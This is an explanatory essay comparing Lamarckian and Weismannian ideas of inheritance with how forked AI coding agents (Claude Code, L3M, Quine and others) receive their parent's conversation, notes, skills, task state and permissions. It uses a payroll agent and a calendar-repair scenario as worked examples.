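# Lamarckian inheritance of acquired memories and skills in forked AI agents

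## Lamarck, Weismann and the copying of AI agents

Lamarckian inheritance is the passing of acquired characteristics from parent to offspring. An acquired characteristic is a trait that an individual gains during its life, such as a blacksmith's strong arm or a pianist's technique. Most biologists of the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries believed that children could inherit such traits, but most in the twentieth did not. Several writers on AI have used the term for the copying of AI agents, which are programs that use a language model to carry out tasks. An agent can store what it learns while it works, and its operator can copy the agent together with that store, so the copy starts with knowledge that the original had to gather.

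### Lamarck's two laws

The term "Lamarckian" comes from the French zoologist Jean-Baptiste Lamarck (1744–1829), who published his theory of how species change in *Zoological Philosophy* (1809; English translation 2000). He argued that when an animal's surroundings change, its needs change, and that new needs lead to new actions. If those actions continue long enough, they become habits, which determine which organs the animal uses a lot and which it hardly uses. He thought surroundings affect an animal's body only through what the animal does, not directly.

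Lamarck proposed two laws to explain how habits change an animal's body and how its offspring inherit those changes. Under the first, the law of use and disuse, the organs that a still-developing animal uses frequently grow larger and stronger in proportion to that use, while those it never uses weaken and eventually disappear. Under the second, offspring inherit these gains and losses, provided that both sexes, or at least both parents, share them.

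His most famous example is the giraffe, which lives in dry country with almost no grass and so has to eat leaves from trees. Each giraffe strains upward to reach them, and its neck and forelegs lengthen a little (the first law). Its calf inherits that gain (the second law) and strains further. After many generations, the giraffe's forelegs are longer than its hind legs and it can raise its head to six metres.

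Almost nobody disputes the first law as a rough description of muscles, but the second has long been disputed. In *Lamarck's Two Legacies*, Lamm and Jablonka (2015) restate the first in modern terms as a law of biological plasticity and the second as a law of phenotypic continuity. The second law was the less original part of Lamarck's theory. They point out that he, like most naturalists of his day, took the inheritance of the effects of use and disuse for granted. He went further by claiming that such inheritance could produce new species, while others had used it to explain only changes within a species.

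### Darwin and natural selection

Charles Darwin also believed that acquired characteristics could be inherited. The German biologist August Weismann (1834–1914), who did more than anyone to discredit the idea, recounts in *Essays Upon Heredity and Kindred Biological Problems* (English edition 1889) that Darwin asked himself whether the effects of exercise could pass to offspring and found no sufficient reason to deny it. Darwin proposed a mechanism he called pangenesis, in which every cell of the body sheds minute particles called gemmules. These collect in the reproductive cells and, in the offspring, rebuild the parts they came from. An organ changed by use would then send changed particles.

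Darwin's own addition was natural selection. It requires variation among the individuals in a population, and inheritance, so that offspring tend to share their parents' differences. When some variants leave more offspring than others, their traits become more common from one generation to the next.

Those conditions can hold wherever the variation comes from. A population in which parents pass on what they have learned can also undergo natural selection, so Darwin could accept both natural selection and the inheritance of acquired traits without contradiction.

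### Germline and soma

Weismann shared Darwin's view for a long time but abandoned it in the early 1880s. He came to the subject by asking how one cell out of the millions in a body can contain everything needed to produce another body like it. In Darwin's theory of pangenesis, the reproductive cell is a kind of extract of the whole organism. Weismann thought this was physiologically incredible and proposed that the essential substance of the reproductive cell does not come from the parent's body at all.

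He called this substance germ-plasm and said it was in the nucleus of the reproductive cells. Its molecular structure lets the cell grow into a new individual of the same species. When a fertilised egg develops, part of the germ-plasm goes into building the body, and part stays unchanged to form the reproductive cells of the next generation. On this theory, parent and child resemble each other because both grew from portions of one continuous substance.

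Weismann's theory divides an animal's cells into the germline, which gives rise to offspring, and the soma, which is the rest of the body, including muscle, skin, bone and brain. In each generation, the germline produces both a soma and the next germline. According to the theory, nothing that happens to the soma, including learning, alters what the germline passes on. Later biologists named this separation the Weismann barrier, and biologists still broadly accept it for animals, with some exceptions.

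Weismann used soldiers as an example. Long rifle drilling could produce a bony growth, called an *Exercierknochen* in German, where the weapon pressed. In Weismann's view, a father might well pass on a skeleton that responds readily to pressure, since that predisposition came from his own germ-plasm. But the son would not develop the growth without drilling himself, and his father's drilling would not make him develop it more easily.

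Weismann accepted that the body must affect the germ-plasm somewhat, since it feeds the reproductive cells. He denied that a change in the body produces a corresponding change in the germ-plasm. A bony growth might conceivably disturb the germ-plasm's nutrition, but it could not alter the germ-plasm in the particular way that would give the son a bony growth. This claim is easier to defend than the broader claim that the body cannot affect the germ-plasm at all.

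His better arguments came from natural history. A queen bee makes only one nuptial flight, yet she performs its complicated series of actions correctly. Inherited practice cannot explain this instinct, because no queen repeats the flight and so none can improve it by practice. He attributed the shrinking of unused organs to a lack of selection. Selection keeps hawks' eyes sharp because a hawk with poor eyesight starves. In a dark cave, weak eyes would be no disadvantage, so average eyesight would decline over the generations. He granted that a pianist's practice changes the muscles and the brain centres that coordinate the fingers, but he saw no sign that children inherit these changes. If they did, talent in a family like the Bachs should peak in the last generation, but it peaked in the middle.

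Weismann knew that all this showed at most that biology could do without Lamarck's second law. He compared the situation to seeing a ship from far off. If its sails could account for its motion, that would not prove it had no engine, but it would be a reason not to assume one.

### The mouse-tail experiment

People remember Weismann mainly for cutting the tails off mice. He did it because he thought the only direct evidence for the inheritance of acquired characteristics came from reports of injuries, such as a cow that lost a horn and then bore a calf with an abnormal one, or a bull that lost its tail and sired tailless calves. In 1887 a Dr Zacharias showed a meeting of German naturalists some cats with stunted tails, whose mother had supposedly lost hers under a cart wheel. A friend later brought Weismann a similar kitten from Waldkirch, a small town in the Black Forest, but its mother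 had a normal tail. Tailless kittens had been appearing in the town for years, and Weismann traced them with near certainty to a tailless Manx tomcat owned by a clergyman's English wife.

Weismann began the experiment in October 1887 with seven female and five male white mice. He cut off their tails and let them breed, and by 16 January 1889 they had produced 333 young. He cut off the tails of fifteen of the early offspring and bred them in a second cage, where they had 237 young. He repeated this for three more generations, which produced 152, 138 and 41 young. All 901 mice born to these five generations of mutilated parents had normal tails. A newborn mouse's tail is between 10.5 and 12 millimetres long, and none of the 901 had a shorter one.

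Weismann's mouse experiment is strong evidence against the stories about cows and cats, in which one injury to one parent had an effect in the next generation. In his experiment both parents had lost their tails, and none of the 901 births showed an effect. It is weak evidence against Lamarck because, as Weismann himself pointed out, an effect might build up invisibly and appear only in the tenth or hundredth generation, which no finite experiment could rule out. He also said plainly that disproving the inheritance of mutilations did not settle the wider question of acquired characteristics.

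The other reason is that cutting off a mouse's tail does not involve use or disuse. Lamarck's laws concern changes that an animal brings about by its own activity, over a long time, in response to a need. Lamm and Jablonka illustrate the distinction with three cases. They do not count a freshly shattered bone as a biological acquisition, because the organism did nothing to produce its new shape. They do count a bone that has healed crooked, because the body's own repair processes remodelled it. They also count a meerkat's learned skill at handling scorpions, which the animal acquires through its nervous system and behaviour. By this standard, a severed tail is not a biological acquisition, because the mouse did nothing to produce the change.

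Weismann described a fairer test. Someone would domesticate wild ducks, keep every descendant alive so that selection could not act, and see whether changes due to walking more and flying less grew from generation to generation. He remarked that nobody had done this in sufficient detail.

### Genotype and phenotype

Germline and soma are kinds of cell. Early in the twentieth century the Danish botanist Wilhelm Johannsen introduced a more abstract pair of terms, genotype and phenotype. The genotype is the information that passes to offspring, and the phenotype is the traits and behaviour that result from it in an individual under the conditions it lives in. Two plants with the same genotype can differ greatly in height if one grows in poor soil. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inheritance Systems* (2012, revised 2026), Johannsen also coined the word "gene", choosing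 a word that did not commit him to any view of what hereditary factors are made of.

The distinction between germ line and soma is not the same as the later one between genotype and phenotype. A skin cell, for example, belongs to the soma but normally carries a full copy of the genotype. The distinction between genotype and phenotype is easier to apply to machines because it does not require cells, only a difference between what is passed on and what develops from it. In these terms, Lamarckian inheritance means that a change in a parent's phenotype during its life reappears in its offspring because it was passed on.

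The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also distinguishes heredity from inheritance, words that ordinary speech treats as interchangeable. Heredity is the reliable resemblance between parents and offspring, and inheritance is the causal process that accounts for it. If a boy plays the violin like his father, whether he got the resemblance through the germline, through lessons or through growing up in a house full of violins is a question about inheritance.

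### Agents, memory and forks

An AI agent is built around a language model, a program that takes in text and produces text in reply. Its replies depend on its weights, a very large set of numbers that the developer sets by training the model before anyone uses it. In an ordinary agent the weights are frozen, which means that use does not change them.

A model alone only produces text. Additional software makes it an agent by running a cycle:

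1. The software gives the model a text that contains its instructions, the conversation so far and any stored notes that bear on the job.
2. The model replies, often with a command, such as one to open a file or run a test.
3. The software executes the command, adds the result to the text and returns to the first step.

The agent's memory is everything it stores outside its weights and can read later. Besides the conversation and the notes, this can include a skill library (instructions or programs for reuse on later tasks) and the task state (the plan, the files changed and the steps still to do).

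Suppose that an agent maintains a company's payroll software. On Monday it spends an hour on failing tests before discovering that the database has to be running first, and it writes this down. On Tuesday the agent's software includes the note in the model's prompt, and the agent starts the database before it tests anything, although the model's weights have not changed.

Now the operator forks the agent. A fork is a copy that starts with the same weights and some or all of the original's memory, depending on how the operator makes it, and then runs separately. If the fork receives the note, it too will start the database first, even though it never encountered the failing tests. A fresh instance, which is a new run of the same weights with none of that memory, would have to spend the hour again.

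Forking an agent looks very like Lamarck's second law, because the copy starts with what the parent gained through its own activity. But a note in a file may not be a characteristic of the agent in the way a long neck is a characteristic of a giraffe, and copying a program may not count as having offspring. It is also unclear which part of an agent, if any, plays the role of the germline. So it is unsettled whether the fork has inherited acquired characteristics at all.

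The other question is whether such copying speeds up adaptation. The usual comparison is with what modellers call Darwinian inheritance (a label that does not quite fit Darwin's own views), in which offspring receive the parent's starting traits, apart from random change, but nothing it learned. Each generation then has to learn everything afresh, and the population improves only through selection among the starting traits. If offspring could begin where their parents left off, a population of agents might adapt to new tasks much sooner. Calculation and experiment are needed to determine how much sooner, and whether the advantage survives when the tasks change or when the parent learned something false.

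## What a forked agent receives from its parent

Current systems differ considerably in what they give a fork at the start. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, an agent can hand part of its work to a subagent, which does the job and reports back. According to Anthropic's *Create custom subagents*, most subagents start with an empty conversation and a message that describes the task, but a fork starts with the parent's entire conversation. A user can start a fork with a command, and by default Claude can also start one without a request from the user.

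### Weights and system prompt

Parent and fork both run on the frozen weights that training produced, and forking does not usually duplicate them. The model runs on the provider's servers, and the agent software runs on the user's machine. *Quine* (Ke, 2026) describes an experimental system of the same name that is arranged this way. The remote model keeps nothing between calls, and a local program stores the conversation and resends it with each request. Parent and fork can therefore use one set of weights at the same time and differ in the text they send.

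A Claude Code fork runs on the same model as its parent conversation, even when the user has set a different model for all other subagents. Other subagents may run on a different model from their parent. For example, if the main conversation uses Anthropic's Fable model, the built-in subagent for searching code runs on Opus for many users. Differences between a fork and an ordinary subagent may therefore come from their models as well as from how much memory they have.

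The system prompt is the standing instructions that the software puts at the start of every request. In Claude Code, a fork gets its parent's system prompt, and any other subagent gets its own from the file that defines it. Developers and operators write most system prompts, so an agent normally acquires none of this text through its work.

*L3M* (Eisenach, George and colleagues, 2026) is an exception. It describes a system that stores everything about an agent in Git, the tool programmers use to record, branch and merge versions of files. Each agent has a persona made up of three files, which hold its working instructions, its personality and memories meant to last. The text of these files goes at the top of the system prompt. Each agent can freely edit its own branch of the persona, and a fork receives the source agent's branch, including those edits.

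An L3M agent that only adopts another agent's persona does not inherit that agent's acquired memories and skills. It starts from the published version of the persona. Only a person can update that version, because text in a persona has more authority over an agent than anything else it reads. What one agent learned can reach later users of the persona only after a person has reviewed and published it.

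### The conversation so far

An agent acquires its conversation by working. Anthropic's *Work with sessions* says a saved session contains the user's prompts, the agent's commands, their results and the agent's responses. An agent that resumes the session has the files it read, the analysis it performed and the decisions it made. Much of this, such as three explanations for a fault that the agent tried and rejected, never appears in any note.

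A Claude Code fork receives the parent's whole conversation and then adds to its own copy. The parent receives only the fork's final result, not the commands it ran or their output. Claude Code also has a command that copies the whole session into a new one that runs in the background. Qwen's *Fork Subagent Design* describes a similar mechanism for Qwen Code, Alibaba's coding agent, in which the fork receives the parent's conversation history, system prompt and tool definitions.

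Copying everything from the parent can save money in both systems. A model provider can store the results of processing the start of a request and reuse them when another request starts with exactly the same text. A fork's first request starts with the same text as its parent's, so a fork is cheaper than a fresh subagent for work that needs the same background. Removing irrelevant parts from the middle of the conversation would lose the saving for everything after the first cut.

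L3M logs every message, command and result for each agent without deleting earlier entries. The user can fork an agent from any point in its log, and the fork receives the transcript up to that point. If an agent adopted a bad plan at step 40, its operator could fork it from step 39, and the fork would keep everything the agent had learned before the mistake.

Quine uses the word "fork" in a sense closer to its origin. Ke models each agent as an operating-system process, which is a running program with its own protected memory. On Unix systems, a program creates another process by calling a function named `fork`, which duplicates the caller. Quine divides what an agent stores into three kinds:

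- The conversation is in process memory, which disappears when the agent exits.
- Short named values, called environment variables, pass to a child as a separate copy, so the child can change them without affecting its parent.
- Files outlast the process, and all agents can share them.

Ke writes in one passage that each child inherits the parent's context history, but elsewhere that the child starts with an empty history. The second version fits better with Ke's argument that dividing a problem among children lets each one work within the limit on how much text a model can read at once. If it is right, a child made by Quine's `fork` is closer to an ordinary Claude Code subagent than to a Claude Code fork, despite the shared name.

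### Notes and skill library

In Claude Code, users write instructions in files named CLAUDE.md, and Claude writes its own notes, called "auto memory", from the corrections and preferences it encounters. Claude Code keeps auto memory per repository (a project's files and their history), and all working copies of that repository share it. A fork starts with the text its parent had already loaded. Both can keep using the same files, which forking does not duplicate, so a note the fork adds can reach the parent later.

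Ordinary subagents receive the CLAUDE.md files (except for two built-in types that skip them for speed), but not the main conversation's auto memory. So if an agent writes notes today, a new session in the same project next week will load them, but a subagent that the agent starts today will not. Users can give a type of subagent its own memory folder that persists across conversations, but the folder contains what earlier subagents of that type wrote.

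A skill in Claude Code is a file of instructions written by a person or an agent, sometimes with programs attached. Skills are stored on disk, where the parent, its forks and most of its other subagents can use them. A fork also receives the text of any skill the parent invoked before the fork. Soldani (2026) points out in *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* that this text enters the conversation once and that Claude Code does not re-read the file on later turns. If someone corrects the file after the fork, the parent and the fork may both continue with the old instructions.

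L3M agents can write their own skills as small programs. For example, an agent that repeatedly reads every file in a folder to collect unfinished items can write a program to do it. L3M checks the program and then offers it to the agent as a tool. These programs are on the agent's persona branch, so a fork gets them. They are not published with the persona, so another agent that adopts it gets the published memories but not the programs.

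### Task state

The state of a task is split between the conversation and files on disk. The fork gets its own copy of the conversation, which usually contains the plan and the reasons for it, but it normally shares the half-edited files with its parent. HexDocs' *Session Management*, which documents a third-party library for controlling Claude Code, warns that forking a session does not fork the filesystem, so any session in the same folder will see the fork's edits. Two agents with the same plan could easily carry out the same step twice or overwrite each other's work.

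Claude Code can keep a fork's edits separate from its parent's by giving the fork a worktree, which is its own working copy of the project's files. According to Anthropic, a subagent's worktree starts by default from the project's main branch, not from the version the parent is working on. The fork's conversation may therefore record successful edits that are missing from its files.

Each L3M agent works on its own branches from the start. Eisenach and colleagues want agents to be able to try different approaches. Someone can then compare the results, merge them, or retire an unsuccessful agent while keeping its history.

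### Tools and permissions

Tools are the operations an agent can request, such as reading a file or searching the web. Developers and users supply most of them. A Claude Code fork receives exactly the parent's set, while other subagents get a reduced one. Claude Code limits how deeply subagents can be nested, and a fork at that limit still inherits the tool for starting subagents, but using it produces an error.

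Changing the tools would also create a mismatch with the inherited conversation. A proposal for forking sessions in the Agent Client Protocol, a standard for connecting code editors to agents, advises against setting new tools when forking, because the agent built up its conversation with the old ones. A fork without the old tools would have a record of actions it could not repeat.

People or other agents grant an agent permissions, which determine what it may do with its tools. Claude Code subagents usually have the same permission mode as the main conversation, but forking a saved session can change the mode. A session that ended in plan mode, which permits reading but not editing, normally resumes in plan mode. Anthropic says that Claude Code does not restore plan mode when the user forks the session while reopening it from the command line. The copy may then be able to edit files that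 the original could only read.

Under L3M's stricter rule, a fork's permissions cannot exceed the source's. An agent cannot write to the record of its own permissions, so learning never gives it new ones. A fork might inherit a program for downloading reports but be unable to use it because it did not inherit the network access the program needs.

### Full, partial and absent memory inheritance

Memory inheritance is full if a copy starts with everything in its parent's memory, partial if it starts with a selection, and absent if it starts with none. A Claude Code fork in the parent's folder comes close to full inheritance, and a fresh instance inherits nothing. When inheritance is partial, what the copy receives depends on who or what makes the selection.

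The parent of an ordinary Claude Code subagent selects what the subagent receives when it writes the message describing the task. A Quine agent can also select what to keep for itself. When its conversation nears the length limit, it can save its progress in environment variables or files and replace itself with a fresh instance that has the same instructions. One agent did this nine times while working through 178,000 tokens of text (tokens are the words and word fragments that a model processes).

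In other systems, software selects what the child receives. *PrimeAgentOrchestrator* (Koch, 2026) describes an earlier system, AgentSpawn, which creates new agents when a programming task becomes complex. AgentSpawn gives each child a "SpawnPackage" of selected slices of the parent's memory from the task in progress, such as code files, documentation and turns of the conversation.

Koch's own system draws on months of earlier work. When the user asks for a new Claude Code agent on some topic, the system searches a database of 715 recorded observations and an index of past conversations. It puts the results in a briefing file and adds a reference to that file in CLAUDE.md, which the new agent reads when it starts. The average briefing contained 11.5 items in about 4,800 characters. Such an agent has no single parent, because its memories may come from many earlier sessions.

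Selection can put irrelevant items in the briefing and leave out useful ones that the search misses. On average across the topics that the stores covered, Koch's language model judge rated only 57.4% of the retrieved items as at least partly relevant. When the two stores contradicted each other, the briefing included both versions, and the agent had to choose between them.

Full copying avoids these errors but passes on the parent's mistakes. Soldani recommends using a fork to continue a line of reasoning elsewhere but advises against using one to check that reasoning, because the fork starts with the conversation that produced the work being checked.

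### The calendar repair

Suppose a coding agent is working on a calendar program. It has discovered that the program's tests pass only if the computer's time zone is set to UTC (Coordinated Universal Time) and has saved a note about this in the project's auto memory. It has also written a script that fills a test calendar with sample appointments. It is now fixing a bug that moves weekly meetings by an hour when the clocks change. It has ruled out the database, traced the bug to date conversion, and edited two of the four files it needs to change.

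Three other agents could take over at this point. The first is a Claude Code fork in the same folder. The second is an ordinary subagent that starts in the same folder with this message from the parent: "Finish the clock-change repair in the last two files, and run the tests in UTC." The third is a fresh instance that receives the user's original request and a clean copy of the project, without the note, the script or the edits.

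| What the parent had | Fork | Briefed subagent | Fresh instance |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| The tests need UTC | Yes, from the conversation | Yes, from the message | No |
| The script | Its location and purpose | Its file name only | No |
| The half-finished repair | The edits, the reasons for them and the remaining steps | The names of the edited files and the job left to do | No |
| The database is not at fault | Yes | No | No |

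The subagent has the file names because Claude Code gives most subagents a snapshot of the project's Git status, which lists new and changed files. It can read the script to work out what it does, but that takes time, and no file records that the parent ruled out the database. The project's memory contains a note about the setting for the tests, but the subagent started with that setting only because the parent put it in the message.

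The fresh instance starts with nothing only because someone first removed everything the parent had left. A new Claude Code session in the parent's folder would load the note about UTC and could find the script and the edited files. An experiment on inherited memory therefore has to clear the files as well as the conversation, or its fresh instances will inherit some of what it is meant to withhold.

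### Stored and used memory

A note copied into a fork's memory changes what the fork does only if the software includes the note in a request to the model and the model acts on it.

Claude Code loads only the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of the main auto memory file, whichever limit it reaches first. *Claude Code Memory* describes this file as an index to others, which the agent opens only when it needs them. The agent may therefore finish a task without reading a note on line 230 or in one of the other files. It can also lose text that was loaded. When a conversation grows too long, Claude Code replaces it with a summary and restores only the first 5,000 tokens of each skill the agent has used, up to 25,000 tokens in all. A fork starts with a conversation as long as its parent's, so its conversation is likely to be summarized sooner than a fresh subagent's.

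Even a note in the current request may have no effect. Anthropic says that Claude treats both CLAUDE.md and auto memory "as context, not enforced configuration". To block an action whatever the model decides, users need a hook, which is code that Claude Code runs automatically at a certain event, such as before each command. In the calendar example, a fork could have the note about UTC in its request and still run the tests in local time. If the parent had instead written a script that sets the time zone and then runs the tests, the setting would take effect whenever the fork ran the script, though the fork would still have to choose to run it.

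An agent can do the right thing without having used an inherited note. A fresh instance might discover the UTC setting within minutes by reading the test files. In two of five small comparisons by Koch, agents without a briefing did better than briefed ones, making up for the missing information by searching the files. The clearest test of whether a fork used a note is to run another fork that differs only in lacking it, and to repeat both runs often enough that chance does not explain the difference.

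## Whether an agent's memory is an acquired characteristic

The claim that a forked agent inherits acquired characteristics is a short argument:

1. The parent acquires a characteristic through its own activity.
2. The characteristic passes to the parent's offspring by reproduction.
3. So the offspring inherits an acquired characteristic.

The plainest statement of this view about AI agents is in a survey of security risks, *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2026). It describes memory inheritance in agents that modify themselves as Lamarckian rather than Darwinian, because acquired characteristics, "namely learned memories", pass directly to offspring. The survey raises this as a privacy concern, since an agent that stores details about one company's staff may pass them to a descendant that works for another company, and each generation can add more.

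Darwin himself did not choose between natural selection and the inheritance of acquired characteristics, although the phrase "Lamarckian rather than Darwinian" suggests a choice. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026), which models adaptation in AI mathematically, defines Lamarckian evolution as Darwinian evolution plus the inheritance of acquired improvements.

Premise 2 separately requires that a fork count as offspring. Premise 1 depends on whether learned memories are characteristics at all, and the survey's terms support both answers. Lin and colleagues also compare the memories an agent starts with to memes, units of culture such as tunes or slogans that spread by copying. They describe inherited tools in terms of a lineage's "capability genome", but a genome belongs to the genotype, whereas characteristics are part of the phenotype.

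### The objection from cultural evolution

Social scientists had this dispute about human culture decades earlier. In *Dismantling Lamarckism*, Hodgson and Knudsen (2006) list Herbert Simon, Friedrich Hayek and several others who described social and economic evolution as Lamarckian. Hodgson and Knudsen think the label is misleading, though it looks apt because people pass on what they learn during their lives. They build on an objection that the philosopher of biology David Hull raised in 1982.

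The objection starts from an example of contagion in Hodgson's *Social Evolution is Lamarckian* (a 2011 essay whose title quotes the view he rejects). A dog catches fleas and passes some to another dog, but no biologist would call this Lamarckian inheritance. The same goes for colds and contagious laughter. So Lamarckian inheritance must require more than an individual gaining something and passing it on.

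Hodgson and Knudsen say the missing element is the distinction between genotype and phenotype. They define Lamarckian inheritance in three stages: the parent's phenotype changes, its genotype comes to encode that change, and the offspring receives the altered genotype. Fleas don't alter a dog's genotype, so the definition excludes them.

They illustrate the need for the distinction with an imaginary planet, where economists from Earth find a giraffe-like animal whose young have longer necks in every generation. The economists conclude that each generation is born with the neck length its parents had reached. Biologists at home object that the young would then also be born with their parents' rheumatism and failing eyesight, and that a calf with a neck as long as its mother's would not fit in her womb. If Lamarckian inheritance existed, something would have to keep most acquired changes out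 of the genotype.

A full fork resembles what the economists thought they had found, because it starts from its parent's final state, including the memory of dead ends. An agent that passes on only its notes is closer to what the biologists expected, because the notes record only some of what happened.

Hull's own argument was that passing ideas from person to person is not Lamarckian inheritance, whether ideas are like genes or like characteristics. If they are like genes, passing them on is copying genes, and no characteristic is involved. If they are like characteristics, they pass directly from one person to another, as fleas do, without altering any genotype.

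The same dilemma applies to the payroll agent's note about starting the database before the tests. If the note is a characteristic, copying it into a fork resembles contagion. If the note is part of the genotype, the agent mutated its own genotype by writing it, and the fork inherited the mutation in the ordinary way. Animals also pass new germline mutations to their young without anyone calling it Lamarckian.

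The second description fits agents better. Hodgson uses "replicator" for anything that plays the role of a genotype. He and Knudsen define it as program-like information, held by an individual, that can represent solutions to problems and that guides the individual's development. The note about the database closely fits this definition.

One could reject the distinction between a characteristic and what the fork receives. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a school, developmental systems theory, that counts as inherited any resource that is reliably present in successive generations and helps explain why they resemble each other. Lamm and Jablonka say that a change in DNA that the environment induces during an organism's life is a character if we regard the genome as a developing system, but not on Johannsen's view of the genotype. By the same reasoning, an edited memory could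 be both a characteristic and something the fork receives.

Hodgson and Knudsen challenge anyone who drops the distinction between genotype and phenotype to define inheritance in a way that still excludes contagion. The distinction is also easy to draw for agents, so there is little reason to drop it. The genotype is what the software copies, and the phenotype is what the agent does. The two can differ visibly, as when an agent doesn't read a note in its files and repeats the mistake the note describes.

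### Notes that result from the agent's behaviour

Defenders of the Lamarckian description can accept that the memory file is a genotype and reply that the agent edited it through its own behaviour. The payroll agent wrote its note because its tests had failed for an hour, whereas a random mutation is not a response to an organism's experience.

Lin and colleagues divide the use of memory into three stages, which show where behaviour comes in. In simplified notation:

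```
entry       = Abstract(observation, task, feedback)
new memory  = Update(old memory, entry)
next action = Choose(situation, Retrieve(new memory, situation))
```

The first stage condenses an experience into an entry, the second adds the entry to the memory, and the third finds relevant entries when the agent next has to act. The agent's observations and feedback depend on what it has just done. Its actions therefore change its memory, which changes its later actions, so in the objection's terms the phenotype has altered the genotype.

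Hodgson and Knudsen accept that a firm can change its routines, which they treat as social genotypes, and Hodgson accepts that a person's behaviour can change his habits. For example, someone who learns a language imitates a teacher and repeats the phrases until they become habit. But Hodgson calls this link from behaviour to habit a "causal cul-de-sac" and argues that it plays no part in inheritance. The link lets the learner go on speaking the language, but the next learner copies the speech and has no access to the habit behind it.

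The argument is doubtful even for people, since a learner who formed no habits would have nothing to show the next one. It does not apply to forks, because a fork does not learn to start the database by watching and imitating its parent. The software gives the fork the parent's note, so the step from the parent's behaviour to the note is part of how the fork came to have it. Hodgson contrasts human culture with an imagined biological Lamarckism in which offspring get direct copies of the replicators, and in this respect a forked agent is like those offspring.

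The reply shows that an agent's behaviour can change what its copies receive, but premise 1 requires more than this. A radiographer who works for years without a lead apron may alter the DNA in her egg cells, but her child will not inherit her skill at taking X-rays. Weismann denied only that a change in the body has a corresponding effect on offspring, so for an agent, the content of the note has to correspond to what the agent learned.

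The note about the database does correspond, but the order of events raises a difficulty. On Hodgson and Knudsen's definition, the phenotype changes first and the genotype then encodes the change. Suppose the agent's copies receive its notes but not its conversation. On Monday the agent finds out about the database and starts it before every later test. It writes the note that evening, so the behaviour changed first.

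If the operator makes a full fork, the fork also receives the conversation. The agent began starting the database because the result of a successful test had entered that conversation, so the fork inherits the text that caused the new behaviour. The heritable text changed first and the behaviour followed, as it would after a mutation. An agent that passes on only its notes therefore fits the strict definition better than one that passes on everything.

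### CRISPR and directed variation

A different definition does without this order of events. The biologists Koonin and Wolf (2009), in *Is evolution Darwinian or/and Lamarckian?*, restate Lamarck's scheme as three criteria for a change in an organism's genome:

1. Something in the environment causes the change, and the change is heritable.
2. The change is targeted to a specific gene or genes.
3. The change adapts the organism to the thing that caused it.

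In a Darwinian process, by contrast, the environment doesn't cause the useful changes. It only favours some of the changes that occur anyway.

Koonin and Wolf's main example is CRISPR, a defence that many bacteria have against viruses. When a virus injects its DNA, proteins in the bacterium can take a short piece of it and insert it at a particular place in the bacterium's genome. The cell makes RNA copies of this piece, and if the same virus attacks again, they can guide the cell's enzymes to cut up the matching viral DNA. The cell's descendants inherit the insert, so they can resist a virus they have never encountered.

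The insert is a mutation, and the immunity develops from it. No immune phenotype existed beforehand for the genome to encode, so CRISPR does not clearly meet Hodgson and Knudsen's definition. Koonin and Wolf concede that there seems to be no general mechanism for turning a trait acquired during life into a corresponding change in the genome, but they call CRISPR genuinely Lamarckian because of how the mutation arises. If they are right, a note can be a mutation of an agent's memory and still be Lamarckian, as long as the mutation is directed. A directed mutation tends to be useful because the conditions it responds to helped to cause it.

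A useful change can be mistaken for a directed one, as in an experiment by John Cairns and his colleagues. They gave lactose to bacteria whose genes for digesting it were defective. Mutations that repaired the defect became much more frequent, and Cairns suggested that the lactose had caused those mutations in particular. According to Koonin and Wolf, later work, including Cairns's own, showed that starvation raised the mutation rate, but not specifically in the lactose genes. Koonin and Wolf use the term quasi-Lamarckian for such cases, in which organisms gain a useful, heritable change in response to their surroundings but the change is not targeted.

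CRISPR systems vary in how Lamarckian they are. In *Just how Lamarckian is CRISPR-Cas immunity*, Koonin and Wolf (2016) describe an experiment on *Streptococcus thermophilus* that disabled the enzyme that would destroy a cell's DNA if the cell had inserted a piece of that DNA by mistake. When such cells could survive, the overwhelming majority of new inserts came from the bacterium's own genome. Normally, then, most cells that take up an insert would kill themselves, and the population would survive through the few that happened to take a piece of the virus. Koonin and Wolf consider this closer to Darwin's scheme. In *Escherichia coli*, by contrast, another version of the system took up 100 to 1,000 times as much foreign DNA as the cell's own DNA. They conclude that random and directed mutation are the two ends of a continuum.

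Some biologists reject the Lamarckian reading of CRISPR altogether, and *Darwin's goldmine is still open* (2012) calls it misleading. Koonin and Wolf discuss a related criticism about horizontal gene transfer, the passing of genes between organisms that are not parent and offspring. The criticism is that nothing Lamarckian has happened at the level of the gene, since the gene has only moved into a new host. Koonin and Wolf largely concede this but reply that the Lamarckian pattern applies to organisms, not to genes.

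That exchange also helps with Hull's objection. Hull follows the idea as it spreads from host to host, while Lin and colleagues follow the agent. Both descriptions can be accurate when an agent picks up an existing idea. Hull's doesn't fit when the agent works something out for itself, because no earlier copy of the idea existed to spread.

Agents can also store memories without direction. Lin and colleagues exclude from their survey any system that adds every interaction to its memory, because nothing steers those additions towards better performance. A complete conversation log, for example, contains the discovery about the database only because it contains everything. An operator might also let a hundred forks save random excerpts from their logs and keep the forks that do best. The surviving forks' memories would be useful because of selection, as in *Streptococcus thermophilus*.

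### Four notes in one memory file

"Lamarckian" can therefore mean at least three things when it describes an agent's memory:

- In the weak sense, the parent gained something during its run that it did not start with, and its copies receive it.
- In the encoding sense, which follows Hodgson and Knudsen, the parent's behaviour changed first, and the memory that its copies receive then came to record that change.
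- In the directed sense, which follows Koonin and Wolf, something the parent encountered caused a specific change in its memory, and the change helps its copies to deal with the same thing.

The weak sense does not require the parent to have done anything, so it does not satisfy premise 1. It also counts the fleas as an acquired characteristic.

Suppose that the payroll agent's copies receive its file of notes but not its conversations, and that the file contains these four entries:

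1. "Start the database before running the tests." The agent wrote this after its hour of failures.
2. "Delete the cache folder before running the tests." The tests had failed during a network fault. The agent deleted the folder just as the network recovered, and the tests passed. Deleting the folder does nothing except make each run ten minutes slower.
3. "Salaries are stored in pence, not pounds." A user opened the file and typed this in.
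4. A command that lengthens the database's time limit. The agent searched the web for an error message and copied the command word for word from a page it found.

**The lesson from failure** fits the Lamarckian description best. *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (2025) describes such learning as turning one-time experiences into long-term competencies. One example is Richelieu, an agent that plays the negotiation game Diplomacy against itself and stores what it learns for later games. The payroll agent changed its behaviour before it wrote the note, so the note is Lamarckian in the encoding sense. It is also Lamarckian in the directed sense, because the failing tests led the agent to record the cause of the failure, and that record prevents the failure in future. The agent learned the lesson through its own activity, as Lamm and Jablonka's meerkat learns to handle scorpions.

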